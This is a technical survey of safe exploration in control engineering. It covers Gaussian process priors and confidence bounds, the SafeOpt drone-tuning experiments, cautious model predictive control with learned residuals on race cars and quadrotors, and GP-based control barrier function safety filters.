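# Physical models and meta-learned priors in safe exploration

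## What a safe learner has to know before it starts

Safe exploration means learning about a system by acting on it without breaking a safety limit at any point, including during training. The problem comes up wherever a single bad trial does damage, such as when tuning a drone's controller, treating a patient who has an electrode array on the spinal cord, or teaching a model race car to steer around an obstacle. Researchers in control engineering and machine learning have written algorithms with proofs that no trial will break the limit, usually with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ that the user picks.

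All of these proofs start from something the designer already knew about the system, which may be a physical model, a simulator, a controller with a safe record, or data from similar machines. Learning a prior from such data is called meta-learning. Good prior knowledge leaves little to learn, but it also makes successes on larger machines hard to interpret, because both the prior and the learning contributed. If the prior is wrong and understates its uncertainty, the learner can approve a trial that breaks the safety limit.

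### A drone with two gains

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned a small quadrotor, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, by letting an algorithm pick controller settings and then flying the drone with each one. The control law has two gains to tune. One sets how aggressively the drone responds to a change in its target position, and the other damps its velocity. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the score penalised tracking error and control effort. The safety constraint was that no trial should score significantly worse than the initial controller.

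Both gains could vary from −0.6 to 0.1, a range that deliberately included positive values certain to crash the drone. With the starting pair, (−0.4, −0.4), the drone flew badly but stably, and lowering the gains further makes it unstable. The team could not compute the best pair because the manufacturer's on-board controller is proprietary and they had no model of it. After 30 flights the algorithm had found a pair that gave a fast, smooth response, and no flight had fallen below the limit.

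Here the unknown function f takes two gains and returns a score. A learner can also model the machine's motion. In that case, f takes the current state and action and returns the next state, and the limit applies to the states the machine passes through. The mathematics is nearly the same, so z stands for the input in both cases.

### Why trial and error is not enough

A learner that knows nothing about f can fly the drone with one pair of gains, see it stay up, and still infer nothing about the next pair, however close. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe the general problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, and an agent that can learn only by trying cannot predict which. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the problem "clearly a hopeless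 task" without assumptions, and they identify two separate gaps. The learner does not know where to start, and once it has started, it cannot infer anything about points it has not tried.

Guaranteeing safety takes stronger assumptions than one might hope. Plaut and colleagues give their learner a mentor, who will show it the right action on request, and a guarantee that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as good for similar inputs. Even then, they prove that in the general case an algorithm must either keep asking for help at a steady rate forever or face near-certain catastrophe. Avoiding this requires the further assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The theorem covers the worst case, in which an adversary chooses what the learner faces, so it does not predict how a typical machine, such as a laboratory drone,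 will behave. It does limit what a safety proof can guarantee.

### From a guess to an interval

The most common way to supply the missing knowledge is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. The designer specifies it in advance by choosing a prior mean and a kernel. The prior mean μ(z) is the best guess at f(z) before any data. The kernel k(z, z′) gives the covariance between the values of f at two inputs, so it determines how much an observation at one input changes the prediction at another.

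After n trials the GP gives a new best guess and a new uncertainty at every input. In the notation of Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for one output of f:

μ_n(z) = μ(z) + k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + σ_w² I)⁻¹ (y − μ(Z))

σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k_n(z)

Z lists the inputs tried so far and y the noisy results. K_n is the table of kernel values between every pair of tried inputs, k_n(z) lists the kernel values between z and each of them, σ_w² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean μ_n is the prior guess at z plus a correction based on the prior's errors at the tried inputs, with more weight on nearby trials. The posterior variance σ_n² starts at k(z, z) and falls as trials accumulate around z. Neither μ nor y appears in the variance formula, so a better prior mean moves the centre of the prediction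 but does not by itself change its width.

A standard kernel is the squared exponential, k(z, z′) = exp(−s²/2l²), where s is the distance between the inputs and l is the lengthscale. Values of f have a correlation of 0.61 when their inputs are one lengthscale apart and 0.01 when they are three lengthscales apart. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a rougher kernel from the Matérn family, with a lengthscale of 0.05 for each gain. With this kernel, the correlation between the old and new scores is about 0.48 when one gain changes by 0.05 and about 0.03 when it changes by 0.15. A kernel also has an amplitude, the standard deviation of f around its prior mean before any data. A large amplitude with a short lengthscale allows steep functions. The team fixed these numbers before the first flight and did not refit them as results came in, because fitting a kernel to data that the algorithm selects can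 produce intervals that miss the true function.

A safety proof needs more than an uncertainty; it needs an interval with a guarantee. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved the one that most of this literature now uses, and Vignola and colleagues state it for functions with several outputs:

|f(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ β_n σ_n(z), with β_n = B + √(2(γ_n + 1 + ln(d/δ)))

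With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every input, every output and every round at once. The guarantee has to be this strong because the learner uses the intervals to choose its next trial. The true f can be any fixed function, as long as B is a valid bound, and need not be a random draw from the GP.

Multiplying the GP's standard deviation by β_n gives a guaranteed margin. δ is the allowed probability of failure, and d is the number of outputs of f.

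B is an upper bound on the norm of f − μ, the error of the prior mean. This is the norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel defines, and it depends on both the size and the roughness of the function. With a squared exponential kernel of amplitude 1, a function that changes by 2 over one lengthscale has a norm of at least about 2.3. If it changes by the same amount over a tenth of a lengthscale, the norm is at least 20.

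γ_n is the maximum information gain, the most that n noisy measurements could reveal about f if one placed them as informatively as possible. It works as a measure of how many separate things there are to find out. A kernel that permits only simple functions has a γ_n that soon almost stops growing, since a few measurements settle nearly everything.

With the invented values B = 1, γ_n = 10, one output and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 6.3. Cutting δ to 0.001 raises it only to 7.0, but keeping δ at 0.05 and raising B to 5 takes it to 10.3. A loose bound on the error of the prior mean can therefore increase the multiplier much more than a stricter confidence requirement does.

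Having many input dimensions makes safe learning harder in two ways. First, there are more places to be uncertain about. With ten values per gain, two gains have a hundred combinations and ten gains have ten billion. Second, γ_n grows faster, because the dimension appears in the exponent of the growth rates. This holds both for the bounds that *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) gave for common kernels and for the sharper ones in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026), which also shows that its bounds cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

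### One round of SafeOpt

The SafeOpt algorithm, which Sui and colleagues introduced and the drone team extended, uses these intervals to choose trials. A simple example with made-up numbers has one setting to tune, measured in lengthscales, and a limit of f ≥ 0. It uses a prior mean of zero, a squared exponential kernel with amplitude 1, noise with standard deviation 0.1 and a multiplier of 2.

Before any data is collected, the interval at every setting runs from −2 to 2, so the GP cannot be used to show that any setting is safe. The designer therefore has to name a safe seed, a setting known to be safe for reasons outside the model. In this example the seed is 0, and the first trial there measures 1.5. The interval at 0 shrinks to roughly 1.3 to 1.7, and the intervals at nearby settings also tighten, more so where the correlation with 0 is stronger. The lower end of the interval is now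 above the limit for all settings between −0.66 and 0.66. These settings form the safe set, and the algorithm may try only settings in it.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings near the boundary whose result might enlarge the safe set. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval. In this example that is one edge of the safe set, say 0.66. If the measurement there is also 1.5, the new safe set runs from −0.69 to 1.34. The boundary on the explored side has moved out by about two thirds of a lengthscale, while the other side has barely changed. SafeOpt then begins the next round.

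The original algorithm extends the safe set using a separate assumption, a known limit on how steeply f can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped this assumption and used only the lower end of the GP interval, as in the example. They can still prove safety, but it becomes hard to prove that the algorithm will explore everything it could. No version can reach all safe settings. If two safe regions are separated by an unsafe gap too wide for the intervals to bridge, a learner that starts in one will never certify the other. SafeOpt is guaranteed only to come close to the best setting reachable from the seed.

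The drone flights did not quite follow the theorem, because the team set the multiplier to a constant 2 instead of computing it from the formula, which they considered potentially too conservative for experiments. Thirty flights without a violation are good evidence that the method is usable, but a method that fails on average one flight in fifty would also complete thirty without a violation more than half the time.

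### What the designer supplies

Setting the noise level and δ aside, the designer brings the following to the first trial:

- a prior mean μ, the best available guess at f;
- a kernel k, which fixes how smooth f is and how results carry over between inputs;
- a bound B on the norm of f − μ, which limits how wrong the guess can be;
- a safe seed, meaning inputs, states or a policy that are safe before any data.

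In SafeOpt the seed is supplied separately. The engineers already knew, without using a GP, that the drone would fly with gains of −0.4. For a learner that models the motion of the machine, Vignola and colleagues tie the seed to the other three items. They require at least one policy that stays within the limit, with some margin, for every f that differs from μ by no more than B√k(z, z) at each input. If a cautious designer picks a very large B, there may be no policy that meets this requirement, and then learning cannot start. If B is too small, the designer gets a seed and a fast-growing safe set, but the proof no longer covers the real machine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers at present have no reliable way to derive B from what they usually know.

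### Three ways to leave less to learn

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of inputs or outputs a learner has to model. A learner that models the drone's motion needs no data to learn the rate of change of position, which is velocity by definition. In the middle of a large room, the drone also responds the same way wherever it hovers, so the learner can drop horizontal position from its inputs. Removing an output reduces β_n only slightly, because d appears only inside a logarithm, but it leaves one fewer function to get right. Removing an input slows the growth of γ_n, and the learner no longer has to expand gradually from the seed in that direction.

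A good physical model makes the unknown function smaller. If μ already predicts most of f, only the residual f − μ remains, and the designer can justify a lower B or a kernel with a smaller amplitude. The intervals narrow only if the designer makes one of those changes, because μ does not affect their width. With B and k unchanged, a better model gives better-centred intervals that are exactly as wide as before. In the one-setting example, suppose a model predicts a score of 1.5 everywhere and the designer trusts it enough to cut the amplitude from 1 to 0.3. With the multiplier still at 2, the interval at every setting runs from 0.9 to 2.1 before any trials, and the whole range is certified as safe only because the designer cut the amplitude.

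The remaining possibility is to narrow the family of candidate functions, which the designer does mostly by choosing the kernel. A designer might know that f obeys a conservation law, or that it resembles the functions measured on twenty other drones, and choose a kernel that favours such functions. The function itself can still be large. A linear function, for example, can be arbitrarily steep but has only as many unknowns as coefficients, and Chowdhury and Gopalan note that a trial at one input then gives the learner information about many others. If the function is a straight line, two well-separated and nearly noise-free measurements leave hardly anything to explore.

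## Learning only what the physical model gets wrong

Engineers have equations of motion for most machines they want to control. These equations usually describe masses and geometry accurately, but are poor on a few effects that are hard to measure, such as tyre grip or air drag. A common approach is to keep the equations unchanged and learn a correction to them.

### The nominal model and the residual

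In discrete time, the corrected model is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + B_d (g(z(k)) + w(k))

Here x is the state of the machine at step k and u is the control input. The letter f now stands for the nominal model, the known part, which plays the role that the prior mean μ played before. The GP has to learn only the residual g, the unknown part, which depends on z, a selection of the entries of x and u. The term w is random noise. The matrix B_d has one row per state variable and one column per output of g, and it determines which state variables the residual can change and in what proportion.

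If z contained every state and input, and B_d were the identity matrix, this would be a GP with prior mean f. A smaller z gives the GP fewer inputs, and a narrower B_d gives it fewer outputs to learn.

To get training data for g, the learner subtracts the model's prediction from the next state it measures. What remains is B_d(g + w), and multiplying by the pseudo-inverse of B_d, written B_d†, turns it into a noisy measurement of the residual:

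y(k) = B_d† (x(k+1) − f(x(k), u(k))) = g(z(k)) + w(k)

When the columns of B_d are linearly independent, B_d† equals (B_dᵀB_d)⁻¹B_dᵀ, which gives the residual that fits the discrepancy best in the least-squares sense.

For example, a drone that moves sideways might have position and velocity as its two states, a time step of 0.1 seconds and an unknown extra acceleration g. Over one step, a constant acceleration changes the velocity by 0.1g and the position by 0.005g, so B_d has the entries 0.005 and 0.1. If the drone ends the step 0.03 m/s slower and 1.5 mm shorter than the model predicted, both errors correspond to an acceleration of −0.3 m/s², and that single number goes into the data set. Without the physics, the learner would need one function for the next position and another for the next velocity. Learning one function instead of two relies on B_d being right, because the pseudo-inverse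 discards any part of the discrepancy that B_d cannot produce, and the GP's intervals then don't account for it.

### Planning with an uncertain correction

In *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017) built a controller around this model and tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real miniature race car. Much of the later work on cars and drones uses the same structure.

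In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model to plan a sequence of inputs some number of steps ahead, applies only the first of them, and plans again at the next step. The cautious version predicts a variance for the state as well as a mean. It then holds the mean back from each limit by a margin proportional to the standard deviation. For a limit of the form hᵀx ≤ b, the planned mean m has to satisfy

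hᵀm ≤ b − q √(hᵀΣh)

where Σ is the predicted covariance of the state and q is the number of standard deviations that matches the probability the designer wants. A value of q = 2 allows a violation probability of 2.28% for each limit. Where the GP has little data, Σ is large and the controller stays further from the limit, and the margin shrinks as data come in.

The underwater vehicle has three states (pitch angle, vertical velocity and pitch rate) and one input, the rudder. The nominal model is a linear approximation around level travel and leaves out the water's nonlinear friction, a force that depends on how fast the vehicle is moving through the water. The residual therefore takes the two velocities as inputs and outputs the corresponding accelerations. The pitch angle needs no residual of its own because it is the integral of the pitch rate, so B_d maps the pitch acceleration to it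 with the factor T²/2, where T is the time step of 0.1 seconds.

The vehicle had to follow a reference pitch that went from 0° to 30°, back to 0° and then to 45°, without falling more than 10° below it. The learner began with no measurements of the friction, only 30 artificial data points that set the residual to zero at level travel. It added a new measurement every five steps and dropped the oldest. A linear MPC controller without the GP let the pitch fall below the limit when the reference changed, and the GP-based controller did better. Because the linear controller had neither the learned correction nor the safety margin, this comparison cannot show which of them was responsible for the improvement.

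### The miniature race car

The car's nominal model has six states: two position coordinates, the heading, the forward and sideways velocities, and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. The control inputs are the motor command and the steering angle. A general learner would have to model six outputs as functions of these eight variables.

Half of the outputs, the rates of change of position and heading, follow exactly from the car's two velocities and its yaw rate by geometry, so Hewing and colleagues let the residual act only on those last three states. They also assumed that the forces on the car do not depend on its position or heading. This removes both from the inputs, so the residual is a function from five inputs to three outputs.

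The team first drove 20 laps with the nominal controller. Its model was poorly tuned, and the car drove erratically and had several small collisions with the edges of the track. They then trained the GP on 325 data points and drove another 20 laps. The average lap time fell from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds, and the fastest lap from 9.65 to 9.27. The average one-step prediction error fell from 0.73 to 0.33, and most of the recurring mistakes in the racing line disappeared. The nominal controller had reached higher top speeds, which often caused problems at the next slow corner, so the improvement in average lap time came partly from more cautious driving and partly from the better model.

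The controller replanned in real time every 20 milliseconds, but the experiment did not establish a guarantee that the car would stay on the track, partly because of how the controller propagates uncertainty. After the first planned step, the state is uncertain, so the GP has to predict from an uncertain input, and the exact predictive distribution is no longer Gaussian. Hewing and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian from a first-order approximation. Strict bounds exist for some cases, but the team considered them too conservative and too slow, and chose approximations that needed less computation "at the cost of strict guarantees".

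They also relaxed the safety margin. The controller planned 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead but applied the margin only to the first 20 (0.4 seconds). For the remaining steps, only the mean had to stay on the track. The margin was one standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, a circle of that radius is guaranteed to contain only about 39% of the probability. The chance of leaving the track is smaller than 61%, since many errors outside the circle point along the track or back towards its centre, but the margin is far from guaranteeing the small δ of a safety proof.

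How the team collected the data matters more for safe exploration. A controller that hit the edges of the track did all the driving before the GP was trained. The experiment shows that a learned residual can make a car faster and more consistent after unsafe data collection.

### Why 325 points were enough

A grid with five values per axis has 25 points in two dimensions, 3,125 in five and 390,625 in eight. At the car's rate of 50 measurements a second, measuring the whole eight-dimensional grid would take over two hours, even if the car could jump to a new grid point every time. Dropping three inputs makes the grid 125 times smaller, but 325 points would still cover only about a tenth of it. Spread evenly over the five dimensions, they would give just over three values per axis.

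The points did not have to cover the whole grid. On a fixed track, the car takes the same corners at similar speeds every lap, and for a given corner and speed, the yaw rate and steering angle can vary only a little. The data therefore lie near a loop that takes up a small part of the five-dimensional space. The squared exponential kernel also assumes a smooth residual, so each point is informative about its neighbours. And the controller needs the residual only along the path it is currently planning. To save computing time, Hewing and colleagues summarised the data at each step by ten points along the previous plan.

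So 325 is the number of points needed for one car on one track, driven in roughly one way. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Based MPC for Autonomous Driving Using a Low Dimensional Residual Model*, make a similar criticism of the five-input residual in general. They argue that nobody can drive a car through every region of a five-dimensional space, so earlier projects did well only under specific, fixed operating conditions.

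They use more physics to choose the inputs. They measure the car's mass, dimensions and air drag beforehand and treat the forces between tyre and road as the main source of error. The sideways force on a tyre depends mostly on its slip angle, the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it moves. The forward force depends mostly on the torque the controller commands. Known formulas give the front and rear slip angles from the velocities, the yaw rate and the steering angle. The residual then needs three inputs, the two slip angles and the torque, so a grid with five values per axis has 125 points.

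Li and colleagues shrink the space further by ruling out input combinations at which the tyres would lose grip, and their controller also enforces these limits. In simulation, lap times fell from 119.63 seconds on the first lap to 104.85 on the sixth. The learner added 195 data points in the process, 160 of them in the first two updates. Using only three inputs assumes that the residual depends on nothing else. If it also depends on an input the designer left out, such as whether a patch of road is wet, no amount of data on those three will reveal it.

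### What a small residual does to the intervals

A good nominal model lets the designer lower either the norm bound B or the kernel's amplitude, but these changes do not narrow the intervals equally. The multiplier β on the GP's standard deviation is the sum of B and a square root that does not depend on B. With an information gain of γ = 5, one output and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 4.2. Without a physical model, the designer might need B = 10, which gives β ≈ 14.2. If a physical model accounts for nine tenths of the function, B = 1 is enough, and β ≈ 5.2. This makes the intervals only 2.7 times narrower, even though the function left to learn is ten times smaller.

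The designer gains more by lowering the amplitude than by lowering B, because the interval before any data is proportional to the amplitude. A function's norm is inversely proportional to the amplitude, so a function with norm 1 under a kernel of amplitude 1 has norm 10 under the same kernel with amplitude 0.1. Keeping B at 10 and cutting the amplitude to 0.1 therefore describes the same set of residuals as B = 1 with amplitude 1. But the interval before any data is ±1.4 instead of ±5.2, a tenth of the ±14.2 without the model.

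The small-amplitude kernel's advantage is largest away from the data. At an input measured once, with a noise level of 0.1, its interval is wider, at about ±1.0 compared with about ±0.5 for the other kernel. Noise sets most of the standard deviation near a measurement, so the larger β widens the interval more than the smaller amplitude narrows it. However, how far a learner can enlarge its safe set depends on the intervals at untried inputs.

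With either choice, the designer is assuming that the residual is small. A physical model provides a better f but no bound on its own error. Lowering the amplitude to 0.1 and B to 1 would shrink the starting interval to about ±0.5, but the designer would then be assuming that the model removes 99% of the function instead of 90%. This assumption is easy to overlook in applied work. Hewing and colleagues fitted the amplitude to driving data and used a fixed number of standard deviations for the margin, without computing B or β. In a controller like theirs, the assumption about how wrong the physics can be depends almost entirely on the amplitude.

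### Caution before any data

A later experiment separates the effect of the margin from that of the learning. In *L4acados*, Lahr, Näf and colleagues (2024) present software for running learned residuals inside a fast MPC solver and test it on a miniature car with nine states and, again, a residual with five inputs and three outputs. For their simulation, they deliberately use a wrong nominal model, which overestimates the grip and describes a rear-wheel-drive car when the simulated one has four-wheel drive. Each controller drove for 100 simulated seconds.

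| Controller | Laps in 100 s | Left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 20.3 | no |
| Wrong nominal model, no GP | 20.4 | yes |
| Nominal model and GP, no data | 15.7 | no |
| Nominal model and GP, 400 data points | 19.4 | no |

Without data, the GP makes no useful correction, so the third controller planned with the same wrong physics as the second. It stayed on the track because the GP's prior variance, which sets the assumed size of the model's error, gave it a wide margin and kept the car near the centre line. This caution made it complete 4.6 fewer laps than the controller with the exact model. Learning from 400 data points reduced that gap by 3.7 laps.

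Lahr and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real 1:24 scale car and took their 400 training points from the run in which the GP had no data. The cautious controller thus collected its own data, so the team did not need a reckless first phase like the one in the 2017 experiment. They also ran the method on a full-scale vehicle changing lanes at 30 km/h. The residual there had six inputs and four outputs, and 136 data points from an earlier run with the nominal controller were enough to make an unsatisfactory manoeuvre smooth and accurate. The method still propagates uncertainty only approximately, so these results are evidence that the approach works but do not prove it. Researchers continue to use the combination for racing, most recently in *MAP2* (2026).

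### A drone whose error depends on its speed

Physics can reduce a larger system even more. In *Data-Driven MPC for Quadrotors*, Torrente, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) fly a drone whose state has 13 dimensions: three for position, four for orientation, three for velocity and three for rotation. Adding the four rotor thrusts makes 17 possible inputs, and a grid with five values per input would need about 763 billion points.

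The nominal model treats the drone as a rigid body without air resistance, so its errors at high speed are mostly aerodynamic. Air resistance depends on the drone's speed along each of its body axes. Torrente and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the error along each axis depends only on the speed along that axis. This leaves three functions of one variable each, so five values per axis make 15 points in total. In their simulations, using more than about 20 points per function hardly improved the predictions, and they used 20 in the real flights.

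The drone reached 14 m/s and accelerations above 4g. Compared with the nominal model, the GP correction reduced the average tracking error by 46% to 56% on a circle and by 33% to 36% on a figure of eight. The correction transferred well between the two. On the circle, the error was 320 mm with the nominal model, 173 mm with a GP trained on the circle, and 141 mm with one trained on the figure of eight. The reduction of "up to 70%" in the abstract is a best case. When the circle flights are broken down by speed, the largest reduction is 66% for the standard drone and 77% for one with a flat board attached to increase its drag. Below 2 m/s, the correction raised the standard drone's average error from 87 mm to 109 mm.

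Learning adds little when a slightly better physical formula can describe the error. Torrente and colleagues also tested a simpler correction than the GP, in which drag grows in proportion to speed. On the standard drone, it reduced the error by 47% on the circle and 33% on the figure of eight, nearly the same as the GP. With the board attached, drag was no longer proportional to speed. The linear correction then did much worse, and the drone crashed in the fastest flights, while the GP still reduced the error by 59%.

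These flights tested accuracy, and the method did not account for safety. There were no obstacles, and the controller ignored the GP's variance. The training data came from flights with the nominal controller or from aggressive random manoeuvres in simulation, where there was no risk of breaking the aircraft. *Computationally Efficient Data-Driven MPC for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Choo and Kayacan, 2023) later reduced the method's computation by calculating the corrections before the optimisation instead of inside it, and reports up to 50% less tracking error in simulation. The quadrotor shows how small a residual can be on a machine with many states, but a safe version would still need intervals and a certificate checked over the full state.

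### Adding a certificate

A proof for a GP-based controller needs a bound on the model error. *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees* (Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen, 2019) proves that its controller always satisfies its constraints and that bounded errors have bounded effects. The proof covers models that keep learning during operation, but it requires the error to stay below a fixed bound with certainty. A GP interval holds only with some probability, so the designer has to justify the bound in another way.

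*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that uses the GP's own intervals. It starts from a linear model of a plant near its operating point and learns the nonlinear remainder while the plant runs. Its certificate uses a Lyapunov function V, which is similar to a measure of energy and is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system cannot reach a state with a higher V than it started with.

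Write the linear model as Ax + Hu, with A and H known, and let μ and σ be the GP's mean and standard deviation for the residual. At every step the controller looks for an input u with

∇V(x)ᵀ(Ax + Hu + μ(x)) + β σ(x) ‖∇V(x)‖ + λV(x) ≤ 0

The first term is the predicted rate of change of V. The second is the most that an error within the GP's interval could add to that rate, and the third requires V to fall at a rate of at least λV. The controller chooses the input that satisfies this condition and is closest to what a standard linear controller would do. The states for which a suitable input exists form what Tonini and colleagues call a probabilistic control-invariant set, which the controller can keep the system inside with high probability. As σ falls, the condition becomes easier to satisfy and the set grows.

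The guarantee requires that a linear controller can stabilise the linear model, that the true residual lies within the GP's intervals, and that the errors from discretisation and state estimation have known bounds. It does not require a model of the nonlinear effects. The proof is only a sketch, and it shows only that V falls from one step to the next. The guarantee also needs the controller to find a suitable input at every state it reaches, which a lower V does not ensure by itself. If no suitable input exists, the controller may break the condition at a penalty, and the guarantee no longer holds. Tonini and colleagues say that their guarantees are stepwise and do not explicitly account for the risk that builds up over a whole run.

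They tested the method in simulation on two small systems. The first has two states, and its residual is the square of one of them. The controller left the allowed region without the safety condition, but stayed inside for all 12 rounds with it, while the certified set grew by 28%. The second system consists of three connected water tanks with three valves, and every level has to stay between 45% and 87%. The GP there started with 200 measurements taken around the steady state. Without the safety condition, the level in one tank dipped to 44.8%. With it, there were no violations in five rounds of exploration lasting about 2,000 seconds.

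The lack of violations is encouraging, but the water tanks were not a severe test, because the unprotected controller missed the tank limit by only 0.2 percentage points. The intervals were also sometimes badly wrong. In the two-state system, intervals meant to contain 95% of the test points contained 34% with a squared exponential kernel and 74.5% with a rougher Matérn kernel. Only a quadratic kernel, which matches the true residual, reached 100%. During exploration, coverage was 37% for the first three rounds and 100% from the fourth.

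The safety condition in that system used a multiplier of 2.54, which makes the interval about 30% wider than a 95% interval and may have helped. The system stayed safe even though the assumption that the proof relies on most was probably false for the first quarter of the experiment. This was probably because the safety condition guards against the worst error at every step, which leaves some slack. The multiplier for the tanks, 2.797, also differs from the one in the theory. It equals √(2 ln(3/0.06)), the usual bound for three Gaussian errors with a total risk of 6%, and does not include the norm bound B or the information gain γ.

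## Learning only the error in the safety condition

The controller of Tonini and colleagues learns a correction for each state of the plant, but its safety condition uses only the corrections' total effect on the rate at which V changes. A learner can instead model that single number directly. Most work on this idea uses a control barrier function, a certificate for keeping a system inside a region without requiring it to settle at a point.

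### From a safety limit to an inequality

Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside the allowed region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A system that starts inside stays there if the control keeps

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example α(h) = kh. Well inside the region, h may fall quickly. On the boundary it may not fall at all. The function h is a control barrier function if at every state some input satisfies this inequality. A control Lyapunov function is the counterpart for stability, a function V that some input can always make fall.

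A safety filter takes the input that another controller proposes and applies the closest input that satisfies the inequality.

To check an input, the filter needs dh/dt, which depends on the dynamics. Many machines obey an equation of the form dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u, where G describes the effect of the control. With F̂ and Ĝ for the nominal model, the chain rule gives

dh/dt = ∇h(x)ᵀ(F̂(x) + Ĝ(x)u) + b(x) + a(x)ᵀu

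b(x) = ∇h(x)ᵀ(F(x) − F̂(x)), a(x)ᵀ = ∇h(x)ᵀ(G(x) − Ĝ(x))

The first term of dh/dt is the nominal prediction. The rest, a(x)ᵀu + b(x), is the model's total error in the safety condition. For a given state and input, this error is a single number, regardless of how many state variables the system has. Model errors that only move the state parallel to the boundary do not contribute to it.

### A car with weaker brakes than expected

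A car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, with a gap z between them. It has to keep at least two seconds of travel from the obstacle, so h = z − 2v. The input u is the commanded braking in m/s². In the nominal model, the car slows at exactly the rate u. In this invented example, the real brakes deliver only 80% of the command, and friction slows the car by a further 0.3 m/s².

The gap shrinks at the rate v, so dh/dt equals −v plus twice the deceleration. The model error is therefore −0.4u + 0.6, which gives a = −0.4 and b = 0.6. Suppose a GP estimates a as −0.35 and b as 0.5, with margins of 0.1 and 0.4, and the two estimation errors are uncorrelated. At 10 m/s and a gap of 24 m, h is 4, so with α(h) = 0.5h, h may fall by at most 2 per second.

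| Model | Inequality | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | −10 + 2u ≥ −2 | 4.00 m/s² |
| True | −10 + 1.6u + 0.6 ≥ −2 | 4.63 m/s² |
| Learned | −10 + 1.65u + 0.5 − √(0.4² + (0.1u)²) ≥ −2 | 4.93 m/s² |

A filter based on the nominal model alone would allow braking at 4 m/s², and h would then fall by 3 per second. The learned filter brakes about 0.3 m/s² harder than necessary because its estimates of a and b are still uncertain.

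### Learning from repeated runs

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, estimated a and b with neural networks. They ran the machine with the nominal filter, computed h along the recorded trajectory and differentiated it numerically. They then subtracted the nominal model's prediction from this derivative to get noisy measurements of a(x)ᵀu + b(x), and fitted the two networks to them. They put the estimates into the filter and ran the machine again, adding the new data to the old. Because a new controller could take the machine to states where the estimates were poor, they blended it with the nominal controller and increased the new controller's weight from run to run.

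The test system was a Segway with four states (position, velocity, pitch angle and pitch rate) and one input. In simulation, its mass and electrical parameters differed by up to 15% from the values the controller used. The nominal filter let h fall below zero twice, while the learned filter, after ten runs, kept it positive. On the real Segway, the limit applied to the pitch rate. After three runs, the learned filter stayed within that limit on a velocity profile where the nominal filter had exceeded it.

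However, the three training runs used that same profile without a learned correction. As with the miniature race car of Hewing and colleagues, the system became safe after training on data from an unsafe controller. The networks also give no interval around their estimates, so the filter treats the estimates as exact.

In a later paper, *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) show that if the error remaining after learning is bounded, it enlarges the region the system stays in by a bounded amount. If α(h) = kh and the error never exceeds e, then h cannot fall below −e/k, because at that value the inequality stops it from falling further. For the car, with k = 0.5, an error of at most 1 m/s means the gap can end up at most 2 m too short, and halving the maximum error halves that limit. In their Segway tests,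 learning reduced the worst error both in simulation and on hardware. However, they measured that error along a completed run, so the resulting bound is not guaranteed to hold on the next run.

### From an interval to a cone program

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, replace the networks with a GP, which supplies the missing interval. Its kernel includes the fact that the error is linear in the control:

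k((x, u), (x′, u′)) = k₀(x, x′) + Σⱼ uⱼ kⱼ(x, x′) u′ⱼ

With this kernel, the GP's mean is linear in u and its variance is quadratic. The filter accepts an input only if the inequality holds at the lower end of the interval:

p(x) + w(x)ᵀu ≥ β √(ũᵀC(x)ũ), where ũ = (1, u)

Here p is the predicted value of dh/dt + α(h) with no input, w is the predicted effect of each input on dh/dt, and C is the covariance of the GP's errors in predicting b and a. In the learned row of the car example, p is −7.5 and w is 1.65.

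The right-hand side is the length of a vector that depends linearly on u. Finding the best input under such a condition is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that computers solve quickly. A laptop solved it in 7.4 milliseconds on average. The program also contains a Lyapunov condition that brings the car to its desired speed, but it can relax that condition, so safety takes priority.

With an exact model and a valid h, the filter always has a solution. The cone program may not. Castañeda and colleagues prove that a solution exists whenever

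wᵀC_a⁻¹w > β²

where C_a is the part of C that concerns a. In other words, in some direction of input the predicted effect on h is larger than its margin of error, so pushing hard enough in that direction will satisfy the inequality. They check this by testing whether λ, the smallest eigenvalue of β²C_a − wwᵀ, is negative.

A solution exists only if the weaker condition (p, w)ᵀC⁻¹(p, w) ≥ β² holds, which also accounts for how the system behaves with no input. If λ is positive, p + wᵀu must also be non-negative at the input that minimises β²ũᵀCũ − (p + wᵀu)². In practice, a solution then exists only in states where the system needs little or no control to stay safe.

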